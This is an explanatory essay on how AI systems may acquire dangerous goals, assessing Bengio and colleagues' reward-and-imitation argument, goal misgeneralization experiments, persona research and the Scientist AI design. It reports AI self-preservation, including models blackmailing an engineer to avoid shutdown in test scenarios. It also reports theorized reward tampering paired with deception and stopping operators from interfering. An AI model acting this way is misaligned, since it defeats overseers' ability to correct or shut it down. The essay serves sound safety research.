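# Routes to dangerous AI goals beyond reward maximization and human imitation

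## The claim that AI acquires dangerous goals by two routes

In AI safety research, misalignment means a gap between the outcomes an AI system steers toward and those its developers and users intend. The most serious worry is that capable systems will pursue harmful goals, such as keeping themselves running when their operators want to switch them off. A system can acquire such a goal without anyone programming it in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces dangerous goals to two current training practices: rewarding AI systems for results and training them to reproduce what people write. Lead author Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues propose the Scientist AI, which would be trained without either practice and have no goals of its own. How much safer it would be depends partly on whether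 AI systems can acquire harmful goals in other ways.

### From predicting text to acting

The systems in question are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numerical weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes so that later guesses improve. For text, the task is to predict what comes next in a document. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates how demanding this task is with a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. The network needs some version of the multiplication algorithm to continue that page correctly,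 just as it needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches.

Pre-training yields a base model, which does little besides continue documents. Post-training turns it into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions well. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. It can come from human raters, a second network that predicts their ratings, or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

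After training, the model still only turns an input into an output. A scaffold makes it an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model a goal, usually in a user's own words, along with tools such as a web browser and a memory. It then runs the model in a loop. Each time, the model proposes a step, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A goal could enter such an agent through the pre-training text, the fine-tuning data, the rewards or the instructions in the scaffold. The two-route argument is about the pre-training text and the rewards.

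### Reward maximization

Textbook reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bengio and colleagues argue that this can produce harmful goals even when the developer means well, either because the developer wrote down the wrong objective or because the system learned something other than the right one.

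The older worry is that an AI will be given the wrong objective, which is called goal misspecification. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Similarly, an AI with the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could score perfectly by eliminating all life. Carelessness is part of the problem, but even a careful request could leave loopholes, because closing them all might require listing every unacceptable way of meeting the request, and there are exponentially many. Lawmakers have the same problem with companies, which are rewarded with profit and employ lawyers to find whatever the tax code fails to rule out.

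On this account, the problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a developer cares about A, cannot formalize it, and trains on a measurable stand-in, B. At first, raising B raises A, but past some point further gains in B reduce A. A weak optimizer may never reach that point. Bengio and colleagues tell an apocryphal story about a factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was based on number, then huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Human approval is also a stand-in, so a model trained on it can learn to please its raters instead of telling the truth.

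Goal misgeneralization is harder to guard against because the objective is correct. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The game generates its levels by algorithm, so the agent could not have memorized a path. But going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

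Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that separates it from incompetence. They compare two probabilities for the agent's path τ through the new environment: p_agt(τ), which assumes the agent is maximizing some reward function, and p_dev(τ), which assumes it is following an arbitrary rule. Misgeneralization has occurred when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that its behaviour still looks like the pursuit of a goal. Such an agent can use its capability to reach arbitrarily bad states, beyond the accidents an incompetent agent would cause.

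A further experiment in the same work rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and when the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

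These results come from small networks playing arcade games, so they may not fully carry over to large models. The "goal" is also an interpretation of the networks' behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and researchers needed additional tests to favour "move right". Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These fixes depend on someone noticing that the coin and the wall always appear together. That is easy in a video game, but nobody has a list of everything that happened to go along with reward when a general-purpose assistant was trained.

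The most speculative part of the reward argument concerns tampering. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by handing it fish, but once the cub is a grizzly, it can take the fish. For an AI, the counterpart of the fish is a number in a computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that understands how its training worked could recognize that every past success came down to a high value in that memory location. Writing the value there directly would yield the maximum reward at every step, whether or not the system did what any human asked. The operators would object, so to keep the reward flowing the system would have to stop them from interfering, and hide its plan until it was strong enough to do so. The prospect of tampering would thus be enough to produce self-preservation and deception. Citing earlier theoretical work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, Bengio and colleagues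 add that under mild assumptions tampering is the optimal policy for long-run reward.

The observed cases are weak forms of tampering in scenarios that researchers engineered for the purpose. The argument also rests on a debatable premise, that a trained system keeps seeking reward itself. The CoinRun agent instead sought the right-hand edge of the screen, which had coincided with reward during training. Misgeneralization and tampering both involve a goal that nobody chose, but they are partly rival predictions about what reward training produces, because a system that had learned to pursue a proxy would have no particular reason to tamper with the memory location that stores its reward.

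### Imitation of humans

Pre-training on text offers no explicit reward to seize, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it has its own danger because the people who wrote the text had goals, and some of those people were dishonest or unkind. A model that predicts their writing well has to predict what someone with those goals would write next.

The key concept is the persona, a character with its own traits and aims that the model enacts in a given context. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next sentence easier to predict, so training favours models that can do it. A prompt then evokes one of a vast range of characters. If that sort of person would have a certain aim, the model produces words that serve it, even if the prompt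 never mentioned it. When the model runs inside a scaffold rather than a chat window, those words can be commands. Nearly every human author would prefer to stay alive, so self-preservation is among the first aims one would expect a model to pick up this way.

Bengio and colleagues think that training an AI to imitate humans would not limit it to human ability. The model learns from almost everything people have written, so it draws on more knowledge than any one person has. It can use software tools at machine speed, and many copies can run at once and exchange information far faster than people can talk. Even an ordinary human drive could be dangerous in a system like that.

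Evidence for the imitation route has since grown. Marks and colleagues hold that pre-training teaches a model a repertoire of characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and started its private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the phrase with making paperclips, the stock example of a bad goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. The example is good evidence that the goal's content came from pre-training, but because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, it is poor evidence that the model was pursuing one. It also shows that "imitation of humans" has to include imitating the machines in human stories.

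The traits seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied four traits in the language model OLMo-3. It looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and found them within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Those early directions remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training.

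*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether dangerous behavior comes from pre-training text or from reward. In earlier work, Anthropic had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. There were three possible explanations for this behavior in Claude 4. The rewards in safety training might have encouraged it by accident, it might have been a bad generalization from the rest of post-training, or safety training might have left a gap. That training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use, so in an unfamiliar situation the model might have fallen back on what pre-training text suggests an AI would do in such a story.

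Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap is largely responsible. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have), with an emphasis on stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Alignment also improved during the reinforcement-learning stage, even in the comparison run without the extra documents, which is evidence against the rewards being the source. This is one company's study of its own models, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training is the only thing to fear. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might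 have some source of agency outside every character it plays.

### "Two principal ways"

Bengio and colleagues discuss "two principal ways dangerous misalignment and self-preservation could emerge", but they never call them the only ways, and they describe others in the same paper. Some people might deliberately give an AI a self-preservation goal, because they would be glad to see humanity replaced or just because they want a more human-like companion. Users could turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and telling it what happened. They add that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI that is more agentic and autonomous.

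Two months later, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that self-preservation "can come from many sources". He suggested that some of it could come from pre-training and some from reinforcement learning. He also warned that people with access to very powerful models could create systems with hostile goals "just by giving them the right instructions".

The two-route argument is best read as an account of how a system acquires goals that nobody chose, so none of this refutes it. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, which Bengio and colleagues would address through technical safeguards, security, law and regulation. Competition fits this division less neatly because it can produce results that no one intended.

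*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two routes with a single posited root cause, "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never explicitly specified. Imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback both contribute to it. Imitation plausibly brings in human drives, and reinforcement learning amplifies the problem by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. The new claim is broader because it also covers any other process that teaches a model unspecified goals. It does not cover a goal that a user types into a prompt, because that goal is not learned. Bengio still uses the pair in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, which describes an AI that tries to understand the world instead of trying "to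 imitate or please us".

The Scientist AI is designed to remove both causes. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. To prevent imitation, the design converts ordinary source texts into records of who claimed what. The Predictor then treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and estimates whether X is true. Bengio compares current training to training an actor, who imitates people or pleases them, and his alternative to training a psychologist, who explains why they behave as they do. To prevent reward-seeking, the design makes training consequence-invariant, which means that training never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of what its outputs cause after release. Any agency the system needs is in a separate software scaffold that people can audit, with the Predictor as a guardrail.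 *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the guardrail blocks the action if the predicted increase in harm passes a threshold.

Removing reward and imitation from the Predictor's training protects only against goals that come from those two sources. If these are the only sources of dangerous goals, a Predictor free of both should have no harmful goals, and the remaining work is to build one. But if goals can also come from a prompt, later fine-tuning, an innocent task or competition among deployed systems, a developer could train the Predictor exactly as planned and it could still become the core of a dangerous system. Bengio and colleagues accept this for at least some cases. Their safety argument covers misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, but not misuse, malicious prompts or the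 safety of agents that others build on top of it.

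## What counts as having a goal and as a separate route to one

Whether dangerous goals have only two sources depends on what counts as a goal and what counts as a separate source. Under a loose enough definition, even a rock has a goal. Two accounts of where a goal came from may describe different sources or the same one.

### Preferring one outcome to another

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if, other things being equal, it prefers some outcomes in the world to others, and that preference is arbitrary, meaning it could have gone the other way. A chess program qualifies because it favours winning over losing, and its makers could have built it to lose. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, because the data then determine its answers. It gains one if the developer arbitrarily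 gives one category twice the weight of another, because it then leans towards an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree. These are goal-directedness, intelligence (knowledge and the capacity to reason with it) and affordances (the range of things a system can do to the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one should remove most of that risk. Their Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goal-directedness and restricts the affordances.

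The definition usefully avoids any reference to feelings or consciousness, but it does not settle which parts belong to the system. One has to specify those parts before asking whether the system has a goal. For example, a neural network that only estimates the probability that White will win from any chess position is a classifier and has no preferences. If a few lines of code are added that try every legal move for White and play the one with the highest estimate, the combined system plays to win. If the code picks the lowest estimate instead, the system plays to lose, even though the network is the same. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this point for language models. They write that a model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that a scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way by putting goals into its input.

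### Reading goals off behaviour

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so most accounts infer it from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess computer. The opponent could calculate what the electricity in the circuits will do, work through the program, or assume that the computer has certain information and goals and predict that it will make the most rational move. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance, and for the best chess computers of the day it was the only practical one. He thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer *really* had desires, because the predictions would be the same either way.

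That looks too generous. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raised the problem himself, noting that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent whose greatest desire is to stay where it is. He answered that treating the lectern as an agent predicts nothing we did not already know, whereas treating a chess computer as one predicts a great deal. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact.

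MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned that fact into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success the system could have, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and a degree of competence. They then take whichever of these models predicts the real behaviour best. For a single choice among n options,

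MEG = max E[log p(choice) − log(1/n)],

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the system made, and the maximum runs over the models.

Their example is a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The models choose each direction with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the utility of going that way and β sets competence, from 0 for random movement to infinity for perfect pursuit. The best-fitting model has β = ln 2, which gives the 80%. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how consistently a system steers,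 regardless of direction.

A system always scores zero for goal-directedness toward an outcome it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues add that a system that takes instructions shows its full goal-directedness only if the measurement includes the instruction. For example, a robot that fetches whatever its owner names will look fairly aimless if it is tested only on whether it pursues coffee, but thoroughly goal-directed if it is tested on whether it brings what the owner asked for.

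MEG depends heavily on what one chooses to measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets a perfect score if its own actions are treated as the goal, so the score is of little use for a language model judged only on the text it produces. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure is possible. A mouse's path through a maze may be consistent with wanting a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every path ends in the same place, so random wandering cannot be distinguished from pursuit of a goal.

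These are good objections to ranking systems by how goal-directed they are. They are weaker objections to studying routes to dangerous goals, which only requires checking whether a particular harmful pursuit, described the same way each time, continues when something about the system changes.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a comparison of this kind into their definition of an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

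The thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with its design process* does qualify. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network stops adapting when training ends, but training would have produced a different network in a different world. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which supports the two-route argument's focus on training. The conclusion is weaker for a language model, which can change its plan once its input describes the new situation.

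### Four places where a goal can sit

A model's weights can encode a goal, such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right. This tendency wasn't in any instruction, and it would have persisted in every new level until someone retrained the network.

A goal can also be in the context, the text the model is currently processing. This includes the user's request, documents the model has opened and notes it saved earlier. Deleting the text removes the goal, unless a copy remains in the system's memory.

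Less obviously, a goal can be in the scaffold, the code that calls the model. For example, a program might use a model to estimate how many sales each of a hundred advertisements would produce, run the best one, and then repeat the process with a hundred variations on it. No single request instructs the model to increase sales. The model only makes forecasts, and the goal is in the loop that acts on them. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of what the agent values. That is plausible, but the state could be outside the network, in a text file or a line of code.

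Finally, a population of systems can have a goal that none of its members has. Suppose people keep the assistants they find hardest to stop using and abandon the others. Over time, the assistants in use will become more absorbing, much as if someone were designing them to be, even if none of them acts to hold anyone's attention.

How a goal arose is a separate question from where it is stored. A preference in a model's weights may have come from reward, from human text, or from a developer repeatedly discarding models that lacked it.

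### Content, ability and readiness

The content of a goal is the outcome pursued. Pursuing it takes ability and readiness, meaning a disposition to use that ability. An instruction to raise money for a hospital specifies an outcome, but it does not give the system the ability to raise money, or much of a disposition to keep trying when the first donor refuses.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured readiness separately from ability. Their score is

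GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong one that slacks off scores less.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To find R*, the researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of one block when that was the whole task, then simulated the towers that a builder with that accuracy would choose. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts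 designed to motivate them helped only somewhat.

Although those models are old and their scores are no guide to current agents, the separation is still useful. The same prompt gave every model the same goal, but the models differed in how fully they used their abilities to pursue it. That difference must come from the models themselves, and so mostly from their training.

The prompt may not supply all of the content, either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.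 When two equally short paths led to the goal and only one contained a key, the model picked up the key about 67% of the time.

Nobody asked the model to collect keys, so its attraction to them may have come from its training, perhaps from games in which keys are useful. But the instructions explained what keys and doors were, and that alone might have drawn the model towards the key. Running the test without that explanation would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

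Arghal and colleagues also decoded the approximate positions of the model and the goal square from the network's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with these positions. Information about a goal from a prompt can therefore be present inside the network while it works, without any change to the weights.

If a route is whatever supplies *readiness*, then nearly everything leads back to training, and the claim that there are only two routes is close to correct. That claim is harder to defend if a route is whatever supplies *content*. Content is the better basis for counting routes because it determines whether a goal is dangerous or harmless. With the same readiness to follow instructions, a model can help one user plan a vaccination campaign and another plan a poisoning.

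### The argument that the list is complete

Someone who wanted to show that reward and imitation are the only routes could argue as follows:

1. Training fixes an AI system's goals.
2. Developers train capable systems by reward or by imitation.
3. Therefore, every dangerous goal comes from reward or from imitation.

The first premise has some support in the literature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also names two sources of misalignment, although it divides them differently: specification gaming, which results from a flawed reward or flawed training data, and goal misgeneralization. It describes both as properties of the AI system, not of its deployment setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification to include an imperfect goal that a *user* gives the model, which happens after training.

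A defender of the first premise could reply that training fixes a general rule, such as "do what the instructions ask", and that a user's request only triggers it. That is true, but the premise still fails, because a rule that fits every possible request cannot explain why the system is pursuing this one. Similarly, a lift's wiring makes it go to whichever floor someone selects, so the wiring does not explain why the lift is now on the ninth.

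The premise has a second problem. After training, companies and users decide which systems to keep, copy and run more often. These choices can change which goals are common without changing any weights, so training could fix each system's goals without determining the goals of the population. Bengio and colleagues guard against part of this problem by requiring consequence-invariant training.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how broadly one defines its terms. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes imitation learning as supervised learning from answers that humans provide. But fine-tuning examples can also come from another AI or a computer program, and they can contain things that no one would sincerely say. If "imitation" covered all learning from examples, the premise would be nearly true by definition, since a system learns either from examples or from feedback on its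 own attempts.

If all learning from examples counts as imitation, then so does the training of the Scientist AI's Predictor, which learns from records of who claimed what. The two-route argument would then count against the design it was supposed to support. The same problem arises if "reward" means any process that favours some systems over others, because the Predictor's training favours accurate versions over inaccurate ones. The argument therefore needs narrow definitions of both terms, and those leave room for other routes to dangerous goals.

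Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow. Training might give a system a harmless aim, and the system might then find that the best way to achieve it involves doing harm. The harmful step would result from the combination of that aim and the circumstances. Of the four further candidates, goals from users and selection among deployed systems challenge the first premise, fine-tuning challenges the second, and harmful sub-goals challenge the step from the premises to the conclusion.

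### A removal test

A suspected cause is necessary if removing it, while keeping everything else the same, stops the harmful pursuit. It may still not be a separate route, because it might only bring out a goal that reward or imitation had already put there. The second test is to restore the cause and remove whatever reward and imitation contributed to the goal's *content*, while preserving the system's abilities and its readiness to act. If the harmful pursuit remains, the route is separate.

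Switching off the reward after training will not remove a goal that is already in the weights, so the removal test sometimes has to use a system that never received that reward as the comparison. The test resembles Kenton and colleagues', but it changes the system's causes to find out where its goal came from, whereas they change what a system's actions do to find out whether it is an agent.

A thermostat is too simple to be dangerous in the way that worries AI researchers, but it shows that a goal's content can be set after the machine is finished. If someone sets the thermostat in a pharmacy storeroom to 30 °C, the vaccines spoil. Turning the dial down stops the harm and leaves the machinery unchanged. There is no reward or imitation to remove, because nobody trained the thermostat. Its wiring makes it ready to pursue whatever temperature the dial sets. Even the fact that the goal concerns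 temperature depends on what the device is connected to. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Behaviour alone does not reveal the route by which a system came to have a goal. Suppose three chess programs play identical moves, and count winning as the harm. A programmer wrote the value of checkmate into the first, the second learned from a reward for winning, and the third learned to predict the moves of strong players. Any purely behavioural measure, including MEG, gives all three the same score. The programs differ in what would have to change to remove the goal. Deleting the line about checkmate stops the first from playing to win. The others have no such line, but the second would have played differently if it had been rewarded for losing, and the third if its examples had come from people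 trying to lose. Direct programming, as in the first program, is also a source of goals distinct from both reward and imitation, although developers do not build today's general-purpose models that way.

A text predictor playing a villain is a less clear case. Suppose a user connects a base model to an email account and asks it to continue a story, with the villain's messages sent to real people. In one version, the goal comes through the prompt, which states that the villain wants to bankrupt a particular bakery. The model would stop pursuing that goal if the prompt were removed. Even if its training text had contained no villains, the prompted model could probably still predict what a person with that goal would do, using what it has learned about business and people.

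In another version, the prompt says only that the character is a villain. The model then has to supply the aim, and it would have little to draw on if its training text contained no villains. This is imitation triggered by the prompt. Many real cases probably fall between the two, as when researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a phrase about a secret goal and it filled in making paperclips. Retraining a large model for every such comparison would be very expensive, so researchers will often need to use small models or indirect evidence.

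The last case is a company that does harm none of its members intends. Suppose a chemical plant's purchasing department buys a cheaper solvent to stay within budget, the production team speeds up the line to meet its quota, the safety officer tests the river on the scheduled days, and the river becomes toxic. Replacing any one employee wouldn't change this, but removing the budget and the quota would. If the managers set those targets and paid people for meeting them, this is reward maximization carried out by humans. The company is pursuing lower costs, and the poisoning is a side effect. If a regulator banned the solvent, the company would probably look for savings elsewhere.

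But the same harm could arise without targets. Perhaps several companies had different habits and never changed them, and the ones with cheap, dirty habits drove the others out of business. Then the test would have to remove the competition from the start, because the survivors would keep their habits if it were removed today. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring each agent's goals becomes computationally intractable once agents influence one another, and they suggest studying goal-directedness as something that emerges from the whole group. The removal test avoids that calculation, but it requires rerunning history, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real market.

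The test can also mislead when a harmful pursuit has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose that an AI agent's training and its instructions would each be enough on their own to make it hide evidence of its mistakes. Removing only one leaves the behaviour in place, so a careless investigator would conclude that neither is a cause. The remedy is to remove both and then restore each one separately, holding the agent's ability and readiness fixed. If each one brings the concealment back by itself, there are two routes, and closing only one will not make the agent safe.

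## What a goal-free predictor is meant to guarantee

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training would be very unlikely to give the Scientist AI's Predictor a harmful goal by any route, including routes other than reward-seeking and imitation. The argument combines mathematics with assumptions that still need testing. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes it in the statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case and "not an absolute guarantee".

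### Recording who said what

The Predictor trains on two kinds of records instead of ordinary text. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because it covers only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. Text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", also becomes a true record when it is rewritten as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

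A system trained only on such records could still become an imitator, because predicting who says what is close to what a language model already does. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, whenever a record has someone claiming X, the system also estimate whether X is true and use that estimate to help explain why the person said it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements of this kind, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Better estimates explain the records better, so training can improve the estimates without anyone labeling X as true or false.

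*AI Safety* gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. An imitator might repeat the claim, while a goal-free predictor would treat it as evidence. Suppose the predictor starts with even odds that the product is safe, and that companies call safe products safe 95% of the time and unsafe products safe 80% of the time. The company's statement then raises the probability of safety only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If an independent laboratory that is right nine times out of ten also finds the product safe, the probability rises to about 91%.

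This works only if "X is true" comes to mean that X is true rather than something like "most people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact can explain many claims by different authors in different languages, along with measurements and their logical consequences. They present this as an assumption to test. It looks weakest for beliefs that nearly everyone repeats and nobody has checked, because both meanings explain those records about equally well. They also specify what converting texts into records must achieve, but don't yet provide an algorithm for it. The Predictor also has to learn from scratch, because an existing language model would carry over its imitation of people.

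### A target with one right answer

The Predictor should output what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a rational observer would assign after taking all the evidence into account. The calculation starts from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal explanations of the world and favours short ones. It then conditions on the dataset Dₙ of n records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

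where y is the statement in question and x its context. In effect, every explanation makes a forecast, and Pₙ is the average of these forecasts, with more weight on explanations that are simple and fit the records.

Training minimizes a measure of error, J, that equals zero only when the Predictor gives exactly the Pₙ answer to every question. If each question has one right answer, a perfectly trained Predictor cannot choose an answer for its effects. A commenter on the forum post announcing the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that several world models might fit the data equally well, which would let a superintelligent system pick whichever it preferred. A full Bayesian average includes all of them, so the objection applies only to networks with too little computing power to find them all, which includes every real network.

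Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on the consequences of giving those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. For example, one trained only on the medical records of 1958 would probably have called thalidomide safe. Bengio and colleagues would not count that as a failure in their safety argument, because they measure risk by Pₙ and not by the unknown truth.

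Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach Pₙ and would then be as safe as Pₙ. The harder problem is that with limited computing power the Predictor still makes errors, and some pattern of those errors might amount to a goal.

### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for a Predictor's errors to form such a pattern. Under this rule, the measure of error, the procedure for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the real, expected, or desired consequences of the Predictor's answers after release.

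A developer could easily break the rule when choosing between saved versions. Suppose a developer tests two versions by publishing their share price forecasts for a month. One does better because its forecasts are bolder and traders follow them, which makes them come true. If the developer kept that version for its accuracy, they would be selecting for influence over the market. Under the rule, the developer may compare versions only on the fixed dataset. The month's events can go into a later dataset as ordinary records, for training a successor.

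The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Training can penalize it for forecasting those effects inaccurately, but not for the effects themselves.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. They consider ways of shuffling possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In their toy example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step, and a published forecast affects which way it goes. Swapping "up" and "down" throughout gives a set of futures that is just as likely. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast probability of "up" exceeds 50% when the number is z. A Predictor with the symmetry must satisfy

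b(−z) = −b(z).

A Predictor steering the number towards 5 would have to push it up from both 3 and −3, which this equation rules out. It could still steer the number back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They prove that Pₙ has the symmetry and require the training process to have it too, though not every half-trained Predictor. They concede that outsiders would find this hard to test, and that exactly how the formal rule relates to the plain one is still an open question.

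The informal case may be more persuasive. Another commenter on the 2025 post arranged training methods along a spectrum. One end is a system rewarded for a company's share price after years of rapid action and feedback, which would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is several steps away from that end, with tasks that are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the other end, training scores only the outputs themselves, not their effects. The commenter allowed that a dangerous agent could still emerge there by accident, but it seems much less likely.

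### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of such an accident. They fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit, A_safe, on how much the whole deployment may raise the risk of H. A Predictor is dangerous if it would exceed that limit even with a guardrail checking its outputs. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

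probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definition of R_shell sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their error J. The Predictors in a band are about equally accurate overall, but they make their mistakes in different places. Some fraction of each band would be dangerous if the networks were drawn at random, as they are before training starts. R_shell is the largest of these fractions, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction within any band. Without the bands, comparing trained networks with random ones would be useless, since almost every random network produces nonsense.

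If one in a billion Predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training raised that fraction by at most a factor of 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. If training raised it by a factor of a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

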